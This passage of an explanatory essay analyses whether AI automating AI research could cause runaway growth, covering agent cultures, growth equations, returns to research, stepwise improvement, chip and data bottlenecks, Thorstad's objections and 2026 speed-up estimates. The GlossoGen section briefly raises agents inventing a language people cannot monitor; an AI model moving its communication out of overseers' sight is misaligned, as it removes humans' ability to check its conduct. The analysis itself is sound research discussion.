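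Lasting learning would also shorten the generation time. Models already learn from one another's published discoveries, but mostly when a developer trains a new model. The table compares a model that absorbs its experience once, after six months, with one that does so every night for 180 nights. The comparison assumes that a model's learning speed is proportional to its ability.

| Value of six months' experience at the starting rate | Ability if absorbed once | Ability if absorbed nightly |
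|---|---|---|
| 20% improvement | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 100% improvement | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 300% improvement | 4 times | 19.6 times |

So frequent learning makes little difference unless a model learns a lot from experience, in which case the difference is enormous. Gradual improvements in learning could therefore have a sudden effect. The results so far are much closer to the top of the table, though tests with a few dozen problems are weak evidence of what a model could learn from months of work.

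### Teams that build on each other's results

Humans needed many people as well as good memories. AI agents can already work in large teams, and a team would resemble a culture if its members kept improving on what others had found. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated world where they could create things and leave them for others. Under some conditions the agents built on earlier creations and set up institutions, but under others their societies collapsed or stopped progressing. The successful conditions combined environmental pressure, limits on what each agent could think about, and lasting shared objects.

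*GlossoGen* (2026) had agents invent new languages. Only models that were strong enough could do this, but some of the languages passed to weaker models that couldn't have invented them. This meets the usual test for cumulative culture. It also suggests a danger, that agents might develop a language people can't monitor.

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a design that comes closer to the human process. A varied group of models proposes ideas, the models check one another's work, and the ideas that pass go into a shared memory and then into the models' weights. Each part of this loop exists, but errors will accumulate if the checking is poor, so gains may build up first in fields such as mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

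Lack of variety is another constraint. Epoch AI noticed that models kept trying the same strategies in its board game, and introduced teams partly to see whether they would explore more. A million copies of one model may be more like one person with a lot of time than like a million people. Research on agent cultures shows that accumulation can start or fail depending on the conditions, as it would if there were a threshold. It hasn't shown that a team that crosses the threshold will make valuable discoveries at an accelerating rate.

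### Which versions of the argument survive

Stout and Hecht (2017) contrast explanations of human uniqueness based on individual intelligence with those based on accurate copying. If copying explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the argument from brain size largely fails. A bigger brain may have been necessary, but we couldn't infer from the size of our lead how much a bigger brain can do by itself.

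A narrower form of the design version could still be true. A small change in the brain might have allowed culture to start, and everything else could have followed from that. But if the change gave humans the ability to learn from what others know, language models already have much of that ability. Anyone who expects a design change to produce a similar leap in AI would need to name some other ability that AI lacks.

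Yudkowsky's separate argument from brain growth also becomes weaker, because culture could have raised the returns to extra thinking by giving hominids more worth learning. Brains would then have grown even if each improvement was harder to make than the last.

The threshold version holds up best because it doesn't depend on the individual brain. It also becomes easier to test. If culture caused the human leap, the most relevant warning sign would be AI systems that keep what they learn, combine it across copies and use it to learn more. These abilities are improving gradually, and none has yet produced a general leap. Exact copying would spread their combined effect much faster than any human invention could spread.

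Vinding concludes that a sudden takeoff by a single AI is unlikely, since human success came from networks of people. But one company can run a great many copies of an AI and let them share everything they learn. A leap driven by culture could therefore still happen inside one organization, even if no single copy was much more intelligent than the people who built it.

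## How AI improving AI could produce runaway growth

AI could leave people far behind through ordinary improvements if each one made the next arrive sooner. It wouldn't need a leap like the one that separated humans from other apes. AI already does some of the research that improves AI. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement accelerates research and how much harder the next one is to find.

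*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, distinguishes three such loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and gets more out of existing chips. In the chip technology loop, it helps design better chips, and in the chip production loop, it helps make more of them. Forethought roughly estimates a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. Most of the recent models describe the software loop, which can run fastest because it doesn't require building factories first.

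### The growth equation

The simplest model of the loop is

dA/dt = cA^p

where A is the level of AI, dA/dt is how fast that level is rising, and c sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, says how strongly the present level of AI speeds up further progress. At p = 0 it makes no difference, and AI gains the same amount every year. At p = 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so growth stays constant in percentage terms. Above 1, doubling A more than doubles the yearly gain, so percentage growth keeps rising.

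The table shows what happens if A starts at 1, c is 1 and we measure time in years.

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30.4 | 134 | 312.5 million |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The columns diverge because their doubling times differ. At p = 1.2, the first doubling takes almost eight months, and each later one takes 87% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years, which makes this singular growth. At p = 0.8, the first doubling takes nine months and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before, so A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. Kremer's population model, in which the growth rate is proportional to the population, has p = 2.

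The exponent depends on the scale we use to measure A. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings in chess, which are logarithms of playing strength. A program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly on the Elo scale (p = 0), but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially (p = 1). Singular growth is less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity reaches infinity at some date, so does its logarithm.

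Some measures can reach infinity without anything very dramatic happening. If an AI stops making mistakes, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its reliability only rises to 100%. Ord says the same of the task lengths that METR measures. An infinite task length would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in the test, and other systems could still be much more intelligent.

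### Where the exponent comes from

We can work out p from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Jones's A was the level of technology. In the AI version it is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the number of researchers.
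- δ (delta) is how productive they are.
- λ (lambda) says how much it helps to have more of them working at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.4, every time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 24%.

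If the number of researchers is fixed, p is 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so percentage growth slows. In Jones's model, technology can keep growing exponentially only because the number of researchers grows too.

AI changes this because better software supplies more researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is L = CA, where C is the computing power available to run it. Putting CA in place of L gives

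dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, δC^λ is a constant and replaces c in the simple equation. The exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 when λ is greater than β. Growth then runs away, because the extra AI labour speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

We can also state this condition using the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips then supply 2.8 times as much AI labour, more than enough to double the effort again. If r is 0.67, doubling the effort yields only 1.6 times as much labour, and each round falls further short. So r is above 1 exactly when p is above 1, but the two are not interchangeable.

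| λ | β | p | r | Each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 15% longer |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Same length |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 13% shorter |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3 | 13% shorter |

The last two rows have the same growth exponent, even though r is twice as high in one of them. A high r with a low λ means that ideas are easy to find but extra researchers don't help much, so progress doesn't speed up any faster.

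Some of these letters have different meanings in the original papers. Ord writes r for the growth exponent, which is p here. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use p for the product λα, where α measures how much research output depends on labour rather than on computing power for experiments. Their r is λα/β, so a need for experiments lowers it. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, reducing α from 1 to 0.5 would lower r from 1.5 to 0.75.

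Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. The AI pioneer Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, suspected that machines could do better. Scientists can share only what they can put into words, whereas all the parts of one large machine can quickly access one another in full detail. He therefore thought that multiplying a machine's processing capacity by some number would multiply its scientific output by much more.

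### When chips join the loop

The calculation holds computing power, C, fixed, but the two chip loops would increase it too. Suppose that every time software efficiency doubles, AI's help with chips also doubles computing power. AI labour then quadruples, and the exponent becomes 1 + 2λ − β. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, this raises p from 0.8 to 1.2. Growth that would slow down with the software loop alone could therefore run away when the chip loops are included, though each cycle of the larger loop might take years.

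Economic growth can also be part of the feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, a singularity arrives within six years if AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors.

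### How many researchers can work at once

All these equations assume that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. At λ = 0.6, a trillion times as many researchers would make a year's progress in two seconds. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A robot factory that brought in any number of today's engineers with today's tools would not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because the engineers would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

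Trammell's solution is to add a variable to the model for the technology that lets researchers work in parallel. This includes anything that helps them divide up a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results, such as the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology to coordinate them.

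If coordination improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual condition for runaway growth still holds. If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

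AI may start with a large advantage in coordination, because new copies of a model can share code and experimental results without years of training. Trammell thinks this could bring a big one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. After that, coordination would have to keep improving. Nobody has measured well how fast it improves, but Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents start duplicating work.

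### Growth in steps

The equations also treat improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to design, train and test each system before it can help build the next one. In an August 2026 paper, Ord shows that these steps make singular growth much harder to achieve.

If A starts at 1 and follows the continuous equation dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one year. If AI instead improves in yearly rounds that each add A² to A, then A is only 2 after the first year, and it goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential growth, because the yearly multiple keeps rising, from 2 to 3, 7, 43 and 1,807. But A is still finite after every round, as it would be in any stepwise equation of this kind, because each step adds a finite amount.

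The same change slows growth in the example with p = 1.2. In yearly rounds, A would be about 26 after four years instead of 3,125, and about 76 after five years instead of infinite.

The doubling time is different from the generation time (the length of a round), and it can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. In the fifth year of the A² example, A doubles almost eleven times, or about once every five weeks on average, although a round still takes a year.

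Ord proves that a loop running in steps produces singular growth if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that their sum is finite.
2. The gains in A add up to infinity.

To meet the first condition, rounds must get shorter quickly enough, not just shrink towards zero. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total eventually passes any number of years. If they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, the total never reaches 1.65 years, so infinitely many rounds fit into that time. The gains can then be small. Adding 1 to A in every round would be enough, and so would adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on.

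A loop must meet both conditions to have a singularity, however far it exceeds one of them. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, but they add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A. Only the second loop has a singularity. But if both start at A = 1, then after four rounds, or about two years, A is a number with 620 digits in the first loop and about 3 in the second. Whether a model contains a singularity can therefore be a poor guide to which process people should worry about.

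A continuous model can also grow faster than exponentially without reaching a singularity if its growth rate isn't a power of A. Ord's example is dA/dt = A ln A, which might apply if each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Starting from 2, A would be about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it would never become infinite. Such growth is a narrow special case among continuous equations, but Ord argues that it is the normal result of accelerating growth when the loop runs in steps.

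### How short the rounds can get

Solomonoff's essay contains an early model in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. In Ord's simplified version, AIs take over the research that doubles computer speed, and each doubling also doubles the speed at which they work. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so speed becomes infinite at year four, as in Chalmers's toy case.

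Solomonoff's own equations include the money spent on machines. If the yearly budget is initially enough to buy AI equal to the whole human computer science community, the equations reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11 years, and with a hundredth they take between 21 and 22, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down, but still thought that growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in the 11-year case.

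Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because training and testing always need that long.

| Time | Speed with no minimum | Speed if a doubling takes at least three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

The minimum makes no difference until just before the supposed singularity. Growth then settles at four doublings a year, or sixteenfold, compared with about 41% a year at the start. This avoids a singularity, but people living through such fast growth would still have reason to worry.

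Ord finds a similar sequence plausible for AI. Progress would start at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth would become exponential at a much faster rate, then level off as improvements run out. Generation times differ widely between parts of the work. It may take decades to replace the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, months to improve the way models are trained, and seconds to rewrite the software around a model. Loops that take seconds affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably soon stop producing gains if the model itself didn't change.

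Davidson and Houlden model the final slowdown by lowering r by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, until r reaches zero at some efficiency ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, which is about a billionfold improvement. Then r falls by 0.05 per doubling and reaches 1 after ten doublings. Progress accelerates until software is about a thousand times more efficient, then slows over the remaining millionfold improvement.

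Early measurements can't show which of these paths AI is following. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would be about 310 times higher after a year but would never become infinite. Someone applying the simple equation to the first three months might still conclude that A was heading for infinity. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, since those determine how far the acceleration can go.

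### More efficient or more intelligent

The machines Good imagined were each more intelligent than the last. The equation L = CA instead describes a growing number of researchers who are no cleverer than before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on other problems.

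*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates efficiency from capability in its growth model. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Models that count only total labour imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, and that no number of copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one either.

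In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another. If AI does nine-tenths of them at no cost, people can put all their time into the remaining tenth and do ten times as much of it. Research can then speed up at most tenfold if every task is essential, but the limit is higher if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little on others. The table shows both cases. The second uses Tadepalli's main assumption about how far tasks can replace one another (σ = 0.61, where 0 means not at all).

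| Share of tasks that only people can do | Maximum research effort if no task can replace another | Maximum research effort at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

These figures are multiples of what the same people would achieve without AI, and greater efficiency cannot raise them. If capability stops improving, research effort stays below a fixed limit while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows.

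Capability can't sustain the loop alone either. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI equivalent to 9,000 more. If AI learns to do more kinds of task without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more of the work. The company could get a large one-time improvement, but its total could never exceed the equivalent of 10,000 researchers.

Runaway growth therefore requires both returns to be above 1:

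- for efficiency, λη/β
- for capability, λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here A stands for the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The lower of η and μ determines whether growth eventually accelerates.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 as before, and efficiency rising in step with A (η = 1), the efficiency return is 1.5, which is high enough. At σ = 0.61, the capability return is above 1 only if μ is above 0.26, which means AI has to take over at least a sixth of the tasks that still need people each time efficiency doubles. AI never has to take over all of them, whereas Davidson and Houlden start from a point where it already has. When Tadepalli ran the model with a range of estimates, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and the efficiency return was usually the weaker of the two.

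Tadepalli's terms don't quite match ordinary usage. If an AI writes better code at the same cost, most people would call it more capable, but Tadepalli counts this as greater efficiency because the AI could already do the task. An AI that chooses research directions better than any person can would also count as more efficient rather than more capable. Tadepalli's model treats good judgement as equivalent to a larger quantity of ordinary judgement, so it leaves out an explosion driven by AI that is better than people at choosing which experiments to run.

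## What could keep the loop from sustaining itself

Feedback in AI research sustains itself only if each doubling of software efficiency leads to at least one more. Better AI supplies more research effort, but the problems may get harder, a shortage of chips may slow the work, or there may be nothing left to improve. Any of these obstacles could prevent runaway growth by keeping the reinvestment factor, k, below 1, even if progress continued.

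### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The fish in shallow water get caught first, and later catches take longer. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one.

Computer chips are a closer precedent. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that found research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because companies put far more people and money into research. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for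 them.

The best reply is that the loop can sustain itself while research productivity falls, if research effort grows fast enough. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor counts, which means r, the returns to research, was about 5. If every doubling of transistor counts had also doubled the number of chip researchers, growth would have accelerated despite the eighteenfold fall in productivity.

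Other fields look much less promising. For the whole American economy, research productivity halves every 13 years and r is only about 0.32, according to Bloom and colleagues' figures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). Whether the loop can sustain itself therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find in AI software.

AI agents may also run out of ideas before people do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. People could still find improvements, so more were possible than the agents had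 found. The agents' results come from a single run, and better models may get further.

Adding more agents might not help much. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction and repetition will increase as developers add agents and computing power. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) also doubts that large teams of agents will bring dramatic gains.

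### Experiments need chips

AI could multiply the number of researchers much faster than factories can make more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments.

How much a chip shortage would matter depends on whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more research labour can make up for a lack of chips. For example, a team might think harder and run one well-chosen experiment instead of ten careless ones. If they are complements, extra labour is of little use without more chips, just as extra bakers are of little use when the oven is full.

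The table shows what happens when labour increases but computing power doesn't. It assumes both matter equally at the start. As in Tadepalli's model, σ measures how easily one can replace the other.

| | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| In between (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
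| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.3 times | 266 times |

It is hard to tell from past data which row is right, because labour and computing power grew together. Staff at leading AI companies increased two- or threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI computing power grew about 3.3-fold. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the effects of labour and computing power using changes in their relative prices. The result depended on whether experiments have to grow with the leading models, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Even a precise estimate might not apply to a thousandfold increase in labour, which is far outside the historical range.

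Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give some teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, those chips can train twice as many models of a given quality. But small experiments may not reveal what works in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Some improvements may therefore help only with more chips, and AI working with a fixed supply could discover methods it didn't have enough chips to use.

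Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on a small scale, as university laboratories do now.

### Training, data and physical work

A large training run can take months, but that time can shrink as software improves. Suppose training becomes four times as efficient between one model and the next. A developer could train for 100 days as before and put the whole gain into a better model, or train for only 50 days and still get the equivalent of twice as much training as last time. Developers can also improve a finished model without starting again. Training time is therefore more likely to slow the loop than to stop it, although Ord proves that infinite growth would require the generation time to shrink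 towards zero.

Data may be a harder constraint. AI models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, though they can generate their own where answers are easy to check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

Many fields lack such a shortcut, so progress could be very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI research needs from the broader ones that matter to the economy. Efficiency gains could accelerate because AI keeps getting better at optimizing code, while its judgement about medicine or management improves no faster than before.

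Optimists expect AI researchers to remove the data constraint themselves. In the scenario Transformer describes, they discover a way for AI to learn as efficiently as people, so it needs little new data from the world. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where persistence and the ability to try a huge number of ideas have recently brought sudden success. The comparison is encouraging for the parts of AI research that can be checked with little computing power, but testing a new training method may take thousands of chips.

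Physical work is slower still. More computing power requires mines, factories, power stations and somewhere to put the machines. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. These delays would mainly affect the two chip loops, so the software loop could still make a lot of progress before physical work slowed it.

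### Low ceilings

Some parts of AI software can't improve much further. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, a perfect version could run at most twice as fast. Other parts have much more room to improve. The computing power needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues think this mixture would produce growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours. If AI makes one of them a thousand times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 50.05. Somebody watching only that process would see an explosion, but the whole job would be only about twice as fast, and speeding up that process further would save almost no time. Progress would resume only when AI started to improve the other process.

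There could also be a limit to how much intelligence helps. A blog post from Princeton's CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of chess, where large increases in computing power bring smaller and smaller gains. If a machine's rate of improvement rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine that scored a million would improve just six times as fast as one that scored ten. The post describes such diminishing returns as very plausible in machine design, but nobody has shown that they apply. Chess play can't improve beyond a perfect game, and AI research may be much further from its own limit.

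### Estimates of how strong the loop is

People who disagree about recursive self-improvement sometimes mean different things by it. METR (2026) notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. It is more useful to ask how strong the feedback is than whether it counts as recursive self-improvement.

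In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast AI software efficiency and research effort had grown. They concluded that r was probably above 1, though they considered the evidence imperfect.

Davidson and Houlden later used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from about 1.4, an estimate for image-recognition software. They raised it because better training also makes models more capable, then lowered it because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing and the remaining improvements would be harder to find. The range includes both a loop that soon dies out and one that accelerates.

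Much of the uncertainty comes from how researchers measure efficiency. The table uses the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and assumes that research effort tripled each year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (an estimate from 2024) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all software improvements, 2025) | 1.1 |
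| 10-fold (all software improvements, 2026) | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate, so they take r to be about 1. They then ask how much research effort the resulting improvement in AI must add to sustain the loop. They measure AI's ability with Epoch AI's index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points must double research effort to bring about another doubling of efficiency, so each point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

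So far the gain has been smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as its engineers' own estimates suggest, the gain was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. But they think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

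In September 2026, Naam calculated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put k between 0.1 and 0.2. His evidence includes OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models completed, without help, about 80% of the tasks that would take a person 15 minutes. Based on benchmarks, Naam would have expected the same success rate on tasks of about four hours. He notes that benchmark tasks differ from OpenAI's research tasks, but the gap is still a good reason not to infer from a benchmark that AI can do research alone. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, because a model that needs frequent help can still save a researcher a lot of time.

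We can use Cunningham and colleagues' method to see how much the assumptions matter.

| Increase in research productivity over the 16 points | k if r = 1 | k if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Naam's result fits a productivity gain of about one and a half times and an r of 1. The loop would already sustain itself if both the fourfold gain and the highest estimate of efficiency growth were right, but that combination is probably too optimistic. Research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, partly because companies now run many more coding agents, and faster growth in effort implies a lower r.

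There is a deeper disagreement about what happens once AI does all the research. People still do an essential part of it, which holds k down. If AI took over the rest and chips for experiments didn't become a bottleneck, doubling software efficiency would double the supply of researchers, and k would rise to r. Eth and Davidson are asking about that situation, so a low k today is compatible with their view. Naam also expects AI to improve itself without people eventually, but he thinks diminishing returns will still prevent a runaway unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise conclude from spending data that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

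### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad wrote before most of these estimates existed, and his case rests on more general grounds:

1. Sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
4. Energy, money and the laws of physics limit growth. The smallest transistors, for example, are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
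5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and other tasks.

To illustrate the last point, Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

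Thorstad concludes that defenders of the singularity hypothesis bear the burden of proof, and that we should give the hypothesis a low probability until they meet it. He thinks Chalmers hasn't met it. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It doesn't show whether returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement.

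Defenders can answer that standard economic models already include ideas getting harder to find, and still predict explosive growth once AI replaces human labour. In an ordinary economy, doubling the machines but not the workers yields less than twice the output. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the economy can build more of both. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that growth can then become explosive even if r is only 0.32. At that value, a 1% increase in machines and AI workers has to raise output directly by only a little over 0.68%, because better ideas add the other 0.32%.

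This is a good answer to Thorstad's second reason, since it shows that diminishing returns and explosive growth are compatible. It is a weaker answer to his third and fourth, because the models assume that AI can replace people nearly everywhere and that the economy can keep building more of it. The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that an r measured in today's economy would hold after an enormous increase in researchers. It still expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doesn't expect growth of 30% a year to last long. Thorstad separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he says deserve serious consideration.

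AI progress since 2024 has weakened some of Thorstad's other points. He wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's measure of task length is at least a candidate, since it grew about 3.3-fold a year. But it grew more slowly than the computing power used for training, which grew four- or fivefold a year. Thorstad also expected the end of Moore's law to slow AI down. So far, companies have made up for it by buying far more chips, but they can't keep doing that at this rate forever.

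He was willing to grant that AI might reach human level, so AI solving famous mathematical problems doesn't refute him. He disputed what would happen after that, and he is right that nobody has shown that growth would stay explosive over many orders of magnitude. But a smaller claim needs less evidence. We can take seriously the prospect of a few years of unusually fast progress without extraordinary evidence, because AI already does some of the research.

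### A loop that fizzles out

Feedback can speed up progress even if it never sustains itself. At k = 0.56, each doubling of efficiency that staff and chips would have produced without feedback becomes about 2.3 doublings once we count the further gains it leads to. If staff and chips keep growing steadily, software progress eventually settles at about 2.3 times its former pace.

The effect could be much larger if AI took over research suddenly. Suppose full automation makes software progress ten times as fast at first, and the number of chips stays fixed. Let λ be 0.4 and β be 0.6, so r is 0.67 and growth can't run away. If efficiency had been tripling every year, progress would go as follows.

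| Year after full automation | Years of software progress at the old rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 |

Progress slows from the first day, and by the fifth year it is slower than it was before automation. But the first year brings more than five years' progress, and efficiency rises more than 300-fold.

The initial tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and a shortage of chips for experiments could make it much smaller. Davidson and Houlden varied the speed-up, r, and the distance to the ceiling in their simulations, and estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, but only about a 20% chance that more than ten would.

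## What AI's effect on AI research has been so far

During 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published the first detailed figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. The figures range from no significant effect to a twelvefold increase, partly because some measure how much code a company produces, others how much its researchers get done, and others how quickly its models improve. An intelligence explosion depends on the speed of model improvement, which usually rises the least.

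### From more code to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on coding and analysis and 20 on choosing what to try and waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding and analysis instant and changes nothing else, the project still takes 20 days, so it is only five times as fast. If AI instead makes them ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times.

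Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that each line of code is as useful as before. Under a standard economic formula, a researcher's output is then multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

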